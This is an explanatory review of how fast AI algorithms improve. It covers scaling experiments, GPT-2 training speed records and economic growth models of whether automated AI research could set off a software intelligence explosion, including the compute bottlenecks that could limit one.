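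Some of the gains that seem to come from better data come from using data more efficiently. According to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a follow-up by a member of Gundlach's team, OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on its small dataset about ten times over. The programmer Andrej Karpathy later matched the smallest GPT-2 on one benchmark by training on less than a tenth as much text, counting repeats, but he also used fresh text throughout and balanced data and model size better. The follow-up's guess is that data quality alone accounted for a 2× to 4× gain.

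The experiment also left out text written by paid experts and text generated by other models, both of which AI companies now rely on heavily. So it may understate how much data matters at the frontier, even if it overstates how much filtering matters. Epoch AI considers data a better explanation for recent progress than scale-dependent innovations, because such innovations yield further gains only when compute grows, and models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

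### Records for training GPT-2

A public contest provides a cleaner record of progress at a fixed scale. In early 2024, Karpathy published a program that trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Competitors try to reach the same loss faster on the same chips and data. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that they needed three minutes by January 2025 and two minutes and 20 seconds by that autumn. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that an AI-for-AI research project had set a record of 77.34 seconds, 35 times as fast as Karpathy's program.

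Nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations. The follow-up to the Gundlach paper estimates that better use of the chips contributed a factor of only 1.1. It puts progress at 1.6× a year by spreading a roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out. That makes sense if competitors were mostly applying ideas that had accumulated since 2019, but many of the later tricks were new. Over the contest alone, the rate is more than 4× a year.

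Some of these gains would not carry over to other models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said certain tricks are unlikely to work on larger models, and competitors tune their programs to this one target. Still, when people applied the methods to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were only slightly smaller.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimiser. They lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. This small improvement to a well-tuned program took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours, a great deal of computing for a tiny model.

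A related project by Karpathy measures cost instead of time and lets the hardware and data change. Willison (2026) quotes his figures: training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall, or 2.5× a year. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough division of the credit:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (fitting the program to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

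These factors are guesses that happen to fit. By this account, hardware contributed 28% of the doublings, data about a third and learning algorithms a quarter. Byrnes also estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, learning algorithms have become at most about ten times more efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.

At a small, fixed scale, the rates from these sources are close to the rate of hardware improvement. The data experiment gives 1.57× a year and the contest 1.6× by the longer count, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year. The much higher rates estimated from released models must therefore come from something that small experiments don't measure, such as scale-dependent gains, post-training or data that only the companies have.

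### Objections to the experiments

The scaling experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the result at 10²³ rests on extending a straight line across at least five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small changes in slope greatly change the result. The revised paper gives 7.9× and 29× for the two measured gains. If they apply at the same levels of compute as before, the simple extrapolation at 10²³ FLOP falls from 14,000× to about 9,000×. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and nobody has spent comparable effort on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept this, and note that people long thought the SGD optimiser was hopeless for Transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the performance gap.

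*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, although the field has produced more than 40, including the Muon optimiser, which alone may double efficiency. One of the paper's authors answered that most of these came after 2023, the end of the period they set out to explain. That is a fair defence, but it means the result cannot be assumed to hold for progress since then.

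Byrnes gives a counterexample in the same reply. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on a benchmark while using about a tenth as much compute, although its paper describes no innovation that obviously explains the difference. Byrnes suspects that the data made the difference, since Gopher's training text included about 20 times as much material from books. Whether or not he is right, most of the gain came from something researchers would not find by ablating published components.

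The most serious omission from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments is post-training. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but nobody has measured how that gain varies with scale. Forethought thinks it probably rises with scale, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model already produces some of the time, and small models produce too few. Beren similarly argues that reinforcement learning began to work once pretrained models were good enough to earn some reward. If so, this advance also depended on larger models or better data, even though its methods look like pure software.

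### Why growing compute may have selected these methods

The record shows which methods people found while compute was growing about fourfold a year, not which they would have found if compute had stayed fixed. As Forethought argues, a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice as training runs grow. A clumsy first version of the Transformer might have lost to a well-tuned LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but even a bad version would win easily at today's scale. The Chinchilla correction fits this pattern, since its benefit was small until training runs became very large, and finding it took an expensive series of such runs.

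This makes the effect of a hardware freeze harder to predict. The most direct implication is that progress would slow, because methods like the Transformer would stop yielding larger gains and new ones would be harder to recognise. But with compute fixed, researchers would also have no reason to prefer methods that scale well and a stronger incentive to find everything that works at the scale they have.

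The GPT-2 contest is a small example of such a world. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied would be expected to yield a gain of only 2.85× at this scale from 2019 to 2023, whereas the contest's longer-run rate implies 6.8× over the same years. Part of the difference is tuning to the target, but part may be improvements that the wider field passed over because they did not matter for large models. A freeze would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress, but not to the rate that the historical record implies for a fixed scale.

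### Why algorithms and hardware are not independent

The formula for effective compute multiplies physical compute by a single number, the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If that gain grows with compute, no single number applies at every scale, and the share of progress credited to hardware or algorithms depends on which change is counted first.

Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10²³. Under the simple extrapolation above, the share of the gain credited to algorithms depends on which change we count first. If we count the new design first, it contributes 6.3× and the growth in compute gets credit for the rest, so algorithms account for 7% of the doublings. If we count the compute first, it contributes a factor of 10⁸ and the new design then adds 14,000×, so algorithms account for 34%. Both answers are correct, since most of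 the algorithmic gain exists only when the Transformer and the added compute are combined.

Hardware also depends on software. From 2019 to 2025, large training runs used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, according to the figures in the reply to Byrnes, while the largest grew from a single chip to 32,000. Coordinating more chips wastes more of their time, so engineers had to keep improving the software just to hold the percentage steady. That work appears in the statistics as growth in compute. The September 2026 experimenters likewise suggest that many model innovations were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure that benefit.

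The claim of independence is strongest for data. Companies can commission, select and clean better text without larger training runs, although generating text with other models also takes computing power. For network design, the experiments suggest that gains depend strongly on scale, but this is still an extrapolation at frontier scale. Repeating the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers at 10²¹ FLOP would test the extrapolation directly, and a large AI company could easily afford to do it.

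## Growth models of AI that improves its own algorithms

If AI takes over the research that improves AI, better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Economists have studied this second effect for decades, in industries from farming to semiconductors, and several groups have adapted their equations to AI.

### The Jones equation and the threshold at r = 1

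In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it in this form:

rate of increase of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

For AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, while δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Kurzweil's model of computing is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

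Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Growth in R raises this rate and growth in A lowers it. Efficiency grows steadily when the two effects cancel, which happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio of the two growth rates is then the returns to research:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

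In other words, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Now let AI do all the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. (This assumes that running an AI gets cheaper as fast as training one does.) With A in place of R, the equation becomes:

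growth rate of A = δ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If r is below 1, growth slows, which people in this debate call a fizzle. If r is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. The table shows the difference when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
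| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months |
| 2.5 | 0.66 times as long | 2.9 months |

Above the threshold, the doubling times shrink like those in Chalmers's speed explosion, and their sum is finite. At r = 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about nine months. No real algorithm can be infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall as algorithms approach their limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, puts those limits between 6 and 16 powers of ten beyond the first AI that can fully automate the research. About four of those powers of ten would bring training up to the efficiency of human learning, and the estimates for the rest involve a good deal of guesswork.

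Progress can be fast even if it fizzles. At r = 0.8, algorithms in this example improve a thousandfold in about two years, whereas at 3× a year the same improvement would take more than six. This is because full automation suddenly increases research effort, as well as creating a feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, argues that a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This jump doesn't depend on r, which determines only whether progress then speeds up or slows down. AI might therefore bring years of progress in months even without the explosion that Good predicted.

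### Estimating r from two growth rates

To estimate r, researchers divide the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Suppose research inputs grow 2.5× a year. If efficiency grows 3× a year, the calculation is:

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.10 ÷ 0.92 = 1.2

If efficiency grows 10× a year, as Ho thinks likely, r is 2.30 ÷ 0.92, or 2.5. The first estimate of r is so close to 1 that a small error could change the predicted outcome from an explosion to a fizzle, while 2.5 is well above 1.

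The growth of research inputs is also uncertain. Tadepalli uses staff numbers, which have grown about 2.4× a year at AI companies since ChatGPT's release. But companies also buy computing power for research, so Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of all the inputs, weighted by spending on each. If salaries were a third of spending and grew 2.5× a year, and the rest went on chips whose computing power grew 3.3× a year, total inputs would grow 3× a year. The same threefold growth in efficiency would then give r = 1.0 instead of 1.2.

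Dividing the two rates gives r exactly only if efficiency has been growing steadily. If progress was speeding up over the period, the ratio understates r because the latest research has not yet had its full effect.

Eth and Davidson collected rates of progress from several fields. The table shows how long efficiency took to double in each.

| Field | What became cheaper | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
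| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | Training | 16 months |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2017 | Running | 15 months |
| Translation | Training | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go | Training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | Training | 25 days |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Training | 8 months (5 to 14) |
| Language models since late 2021 | Running, in dollars | 3.6 months |

The estimate of r is based mostly on language models, since automated researchers will probably be built on them. Some measurements had efficiency doubling every eight months, which was considered too slow because it leaves out post-training. Others had it doubling every 3.6 months, which was considered too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The compromise was a doubling every six months for both training and running, or 4× a year. With inputs growing 2.5× a year, that gives r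 = 1.5. The image-recognition rate would give only 0.6, although research effort in that field may have grown at a different pace.

Tadepalli lists the published estimates of r. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of progress in computer chess. Ho and Parker Whitfill published two more in 2025, for language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
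|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

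The chess estimate has the narrowest range, but computer chess is a mature and specialised field, so the estimate is a weak guide to AI research in general. Most of the other ranges include 1. Davidson and Houlden gave a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after the initial jump, at least for a while.

Some of these estimates rely on the older figure of 3× a year for algorithmic progress. Replacing it with 10× would multiply r by ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1, because r is proportional to the logarithm of the annual growth factor. That would raise the language-model estimate from 1.89 to about 4, but it is less than the "several-fold" increase Ho describes in his essay for Epoch AI. The correction applies only if efficiency grew 10× a year over the same years as the research inputs in the estimate, and Ho suspects that progress may have sped up recently.

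### Efficient AI researchers and capable ones

The Jones equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, all of which are needed. AI can improve its own research by becoming more efficient, so that it does more work per unit of computing on tasks it already does, or by becoming more capable, so that it takes over tasks that only people could do before. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on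 both measures.

To measure efficiency, Tadepalli mainly uses the falling cost of running models, which determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. The resulting value is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could still do. After excluding the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

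In 200,000 random draws from the plausible ranges, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on how the ranges were chosen. Efficiency was the lower of the two values in 80% of draws, which is a sturdier finding. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. The capability figure depends on the assumption that METR's 96 test tasks have the same mix of lengths as real research. If research contains many more very long tasks, capability could be the limit instead.

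### The threshold while people still do the research

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition for the present, when AI only assists researchers. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if progress would keep speeding up with no more people or chips. This happens when the product of three terms exceeds 1:

- **The return to research** is r.
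- **The response of research to capability** is the proportional increase in research effort when AI becomes slightly more capable.
- **The response of capability to algorithms** is the increase in capability when algorithms become slightly more efficient.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the return to research they use 1, on the assumption that both efficiency and research inputs grew 3× a year. For the third term they use 6.5, because multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) has typically added 6.5 points to a model's ECI, and better algorithms should have the same effect as more compute. That leaves the second term:

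1 × (research gain per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The gain per point must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. After models had improved by 16 ECI points, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency now raises research effort by about 48%, compared with 100% in a fully automated laboratory.

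Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation and think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A gain in people's productivity also overstates the gain in research when research needs chips as well. By Greenblatt's formula, four times as much labour speeds up research only 2.1-fold, which reduces the 9% to about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent value could therefore be well above 9%, which is an average over 16 points.

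The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If efficiency grows 10× a year instead of 3×, while research inputs still grow 3×, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but 5% would not. The calculation therefore gives little assurance that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration.

Even if the product passes 1, it may not stay above it. Suppose that training has two steps that each take half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that step may accelerate, but even if the step no longer needs any computing, the total only halves. Other improvements have a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when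 the neglected part of the work becomes the bottleneck.

In a METR experiment on the contest to speed up GPT-2 training, AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour cost more at first, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on a program that people had already tuned heavily, so progress may level off later in newer areas of research.

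An acceleration may also be limited to tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, such as optimising a training program. AI could improve rapidly at these tasks without becoming much better at the work that most of the economy needs. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster on benchmarks, while economic growth barely changed.

### Whether scale-dependent innovations inflate r

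Every estimate of r depends on a measured rate of algorithmic progress, and companies achieved that progress while their training runs were growing. If much of it came from scale-dependent innovations such as the Transformer, part of the efficiency gain is due to the extra compute. The same research would then produce smaller gains in a software intelligence explosion, where compute barely grows, and r would be lower. Ho said in February 2026 that he knew of no model of the explosion that accounted for this.

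Davidson accepted the objection in November 2026 but argued that the correction is probably small, because AI companies are likely to measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Both the old and new methods in each comparison would then include earlier innovations such as the Transformer, so the growing advantage of those innovations cancels out. Only the gains from innovations made since the last measurement can be overstated, and the growth in compute since then limits the size of the error.

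In his invented example, one year's gain is 3.3× at the newer model's scale and 2.5× at the older model's. The following table converts both figures into r, again assuming that research inputs grow 2.5× a year. Its second row uses the doubling times that Forethought calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which compare today's methods with those used before the Transformer.

| Comparison | Gain per year with growing compute | Gain per year with fixed compute | r with growing compute | r with fixed compute |
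|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods one year apart (Davidson's example) | 3.3× | 2.5× | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Methods many years apart (Forethought's figures) | 3.3× | 1.9× | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Davidson's correction is much smaller than the other one, but with these numbers it is enough to prevent the explosion. It would shrink if companies compared their methods every few months instead of once a year, and it matters less if progress is faster. If companies gain 10× a year and the same proportion of doublings disappears, r falls from 2.5 to 1.9. His reply therefore works best when r starts well above 1.

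It also depends on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress, and it doesn't apply to estimates based on the outside figure of 3× a year, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. Those estimates need a correction closer to the larger one.

A fairer measurement also does not show what researchers would have discovered without growing compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had earlier argued that the most important algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. If so, a year of research with fixed compute would produce fewer innovations and smaller gains from each. Davidson's example misses the drop in the number of innovations because it holds the 2026 algorithms constant and changes only the size of the training run.

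Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further to 1,000 changes nothing until the developer has more compute, so automated researchers could discover much better algorithms without increasing capability.

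The real case is probably milder, since researchers with fixed compute would turn to better data and to algorithms suited to their scale. Ho suggests that better exercises for reinforcement learning might even drive an explosion. After weighing faster progress against scale dependence, he considered a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but did not rule it out. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in algorithms in one year at around 15%.

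### Better chips as a second feedback loop

AI can also work on hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a loop in which AI designs better chips from one in which AI and robots build more chip factories. The record of Moore's law gives an estimate of r for chip technology. The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found means that keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took about 18 times as much research effort, or 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times:

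r = 21.5 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 5

Thorstad used the fall in productivity as evidence against a singularity, but the extra research produced about a three-million-fold improvement. By this measure, chip research has had far higher returns than most estimates for AI software. If AI researchers had replaced human ones, and new chips had reached them without delay, progress would have accelerated sharply.

The estimate is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because it describes the decades when transistors still had a long way to shrink, and Moore's law has since weakened. Also, even if high returns make progress accelerate, manufacturing delays limit how fast it can become. If each generation of chips doubles performance and needs at least a year to get from the laboratory into mass production, computing power per dollar cannot grow faster than 2× a year, no matter how many AI researchers are working on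 it.

The software and chip loops also strengthen each other, because better algorithms and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers. In the simplest model, with both kinds of research fully automated, their returns add up:

r for software + r for chips > 1

If scale dependence has reduced r for software to 0.7, chip research with returns of only 0.4 would be enough to pass the threshold. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if software alone couldn't sustain one, but it would probably be slower because it would move at the pace of chip manufacturing.

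### AI revenue that buys more chips

AI revenue is a third route to more computing power. More capable AI earns more, the earnings pay for more chips, and the chips train and run more capable AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with the research loops in one model of the economy. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

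Ordinary investment doesn't have this effect because each machine a factory owner buys adds less than the last if the number of workers stays the same. AI changes this because companies can also buy machines that do the workers' jobs. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain account of the same model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, finds that growth becomes explosive once AI performs just 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy, including research. At 8%, the long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has higher returns.

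The 13% figure rests on the generous assumption that tasks only people can do never become a serious bottleneck, however cheap the automated ones get. If human tasks do hold back output, extra AI workers become less and less useful and growth trails off, unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. An economy just above the threshold could also take many decades to reach the explosive stage. In a simulation that also leaves out bottlenecks, with software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

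The same loop can run inside a single company. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown around 3× a year, and faster at some. If the best models gain 14 ECI points a year, each point goes with about 8% more revenue. By the reasoning behind their 15% threshold, that is roughly half of what this loop would need to sustain itself through training spending alone. Their estimate for the software loop, 9% a point, is also a little over half of the threshold. In their model the two add up, so together they would just pass it. The revenue would also pay for experiments and AI researchers.

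This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats all revenue growth as the result of better models, and much of that growth comes from new customers for existing models. Companies also spend far more than they earn, so their funding depends on investors' expectations. Investors can pay for chips years before the revenue arrives if they are confident, but the loop can stop if they lose confidence, even while models are still improving.

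### How hardware sets the pace when software alone would fizzle

The table compares the strength of the loops with the time each takes to complete a round.

| Loop | Evidence on strength | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | r between about 0.8 and 2 in most estimates, less after correcting for scale | About three months to train a new model |
| Better chips | r of about 5 in the past | Many months to change production and make a stock of new chips |
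| More chip factories | No historical estimate, because people and not AI built past factories | Years of construction |
| Revenue that buys chips | Perhaps half the strength needed by itself | Around two years to build a very large data centre |

The software loop is the fastest, but also the most likely to fall short. Its delay can also shrink, because, as Eth and Davidson note, a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs instead of improving its models. If efficiency rises tenfold and the company splits the gain evenly, training takes a third as long and effective compute still triples. The construction of factories and power lines cannot be sped up this way, and it faces opposition that software does not. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months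 of 2026.

If r for software is below 1, automated research cannot accelerate forever on fixed chips, but it can multiply the effect of any growth in computing power. Suppose AI does all the software research and the computing available to it grows at a steady rate. The Jones equation then leads to steady growth in efficiency:

growth rate of efficiency = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth rate of computing power

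Take the recent 49% a year improvement in AI chips per dollar, with no increase in spending:

| r | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5× |
| 0.7 | 2.5× |
| 0.8 | 4.9× |
| 0.9 | 36× |

In these cases, sustained growth depends on hardware, because algorithmic efficiency would gradually stop growing if chips stopped improving. Yet at r = 0.8, algorithms account for four-fifths of the growth in effective compute. A record in which algorithms contribute far more than chips is therefore to be expected even if chips are the limit.

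## Whether more researchers can make up for fixed computing power

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. According to the compute-bottleneck objection, automation could make researchers abundant without increasing the number of experiments they can run, and experiments would then limit the pace of progress. Tadepalli's simulations cover only the computing that runs AI researchers and leave out any shortage of computing for training and experiments, so the 49% of draws that ended in an explosion have no bearing on the objection.

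The imbalance could be extreme. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from the roughly 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day. An AI agent produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, one company could therefore run:

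10¹³ ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The dispute is about how well added researchers can replace computing power. Sceptics expect most of them to be left waiting for chips, while their opponents expect them to design better experiments and so need fewer.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

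Economists often describe such replacement with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

F = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and F is the research effort they produce together. The weight α reflects how much compute matters at the start. If we measure everything relative to today, K, L and F all begin at 1.

The exponent ρ describes how easily labour replaces compute. At ρ = 1, either input can fully replace the other. At ρ = 0, the function becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), the same form as Greenblatt's formula, in which more labour always helps. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input holds back the other. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero as L grows, and with K fixed at 1, research effort can never exceed:

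ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would make research only 5.7 times as fast. The table also gives the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which many economists report instead of ρ.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 10× labour | With 1,000× | With 1 million× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
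| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | None |

The value of ρ makes little difference to the effect of a tenfold increase in labour unless ρ is very low, but it almost entirely determines the effect of a millionfold increase. The result also depends on α, the weight on compute. Raising α from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7× to 2.8× at ρ = −0.4, and from 32× to 7.6× at ρ = −0.2.

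A limit on speed also limits how far a burst of progress can go, because ideas get harder to find along the way. In the Jones equation, progress falls back to its starting pace once algorithms have improved by a factor of:

ceiling^r

With a ceiling of 5.7× and r = 1, the improvement is 5.7-fold. With r = 1.89, the central estimate for language models, it is about 26-fold. Progress would continue after that, but more slowly than before automation, unless the company got more chips.

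### Estimates from the wider economy

The figure of −0.4 comes from a study of American factories that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. A sceptical post by Epoch AI cited the study and concluded that a software-only singularity would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold, which agrees with the calculation above for r = 1. Tom Davidson discusses the figure and quotes the post in a research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2× to 100×.

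Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists often fit them to data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers think faster or better. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. That alone would exceed the 5.7× ceiling, though guesses from eight people are weak evidence.

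Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero when measured over long periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested that companies need time to invent methods that make good use of whatever has become plentiful. Factories may take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a ceiling below 10× implausible and one below 30× doubtful. With unlimited talent, a laboratory could run smaller experiments, abandon failures early and optimise every part of its software. These are real options, but nobody has measured their combined effect, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low.

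The history of AI provides a test that does not depend on factories. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimated that the computing available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, while research labour had grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If the two inputs mattered equally at the start, labour grew a thousandfold and ρ was −0.4, the compute term in the function would have shrunk to 0.0006 and the labour term to 0.06. Labour would now be by far the scarcer input, and doubling the chips would speed up research by less than 1%.

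AI companies would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars on research chips for such a small gain. Anyone defending ρ = −0.4 would have to assume that chips were so scarce in 2012 that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing. Davidson found the objection compelling and leaned further towards values above −0.2.

### Experiments that grow with the largest models

The objection still holds if progress depends on experiments near the scale of the largest models, rather than on computing power as such. Small tests can miss the benefit of innovations whose effect depends on scale.

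Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% as much compute as the largest training run. A company whose largest run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and which has 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for research, can run 50 such experiments. If both amounts grow 25-fold in two years, it can still run only 50. The supply of useful experiments has not grown, so labour need not have become the bottleneck.

Better algorithms do not obviously remove the limit that fixed computing power places on experiments. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If those experiments remain useful, both inputs grow during a software explosion and the limit disappears. But the same algorithms also make the largest training run produce a more capable model, so an experiment at 1% of the new frontier takes as many FLOP as before. The company could avoid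 this problem by keeping its target capability fixed for a while and finding ways to train equally capable models with less and less compute.

It could also learn to extrapolate from smaller tests. If experiments 0.01% the size of the largest run were informative enough, the company in the example could run 5,000 instead of 50. This would raise the ceiling a hundredfold at most, and only once. For progress to keep accelerating, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller experiments.

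Davidson also argues that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. This would be stronger evidence if labour had stayed the same. In the forum discussion, he guessed that it had grown about a hundredfold, equivalent to perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. At ρ = −0.4, ten times as much labour still makes research 2.4 times as fast, so the steady progress is compatible with a limit on how much extra labour can speed up research, which researchers have not yet reached.

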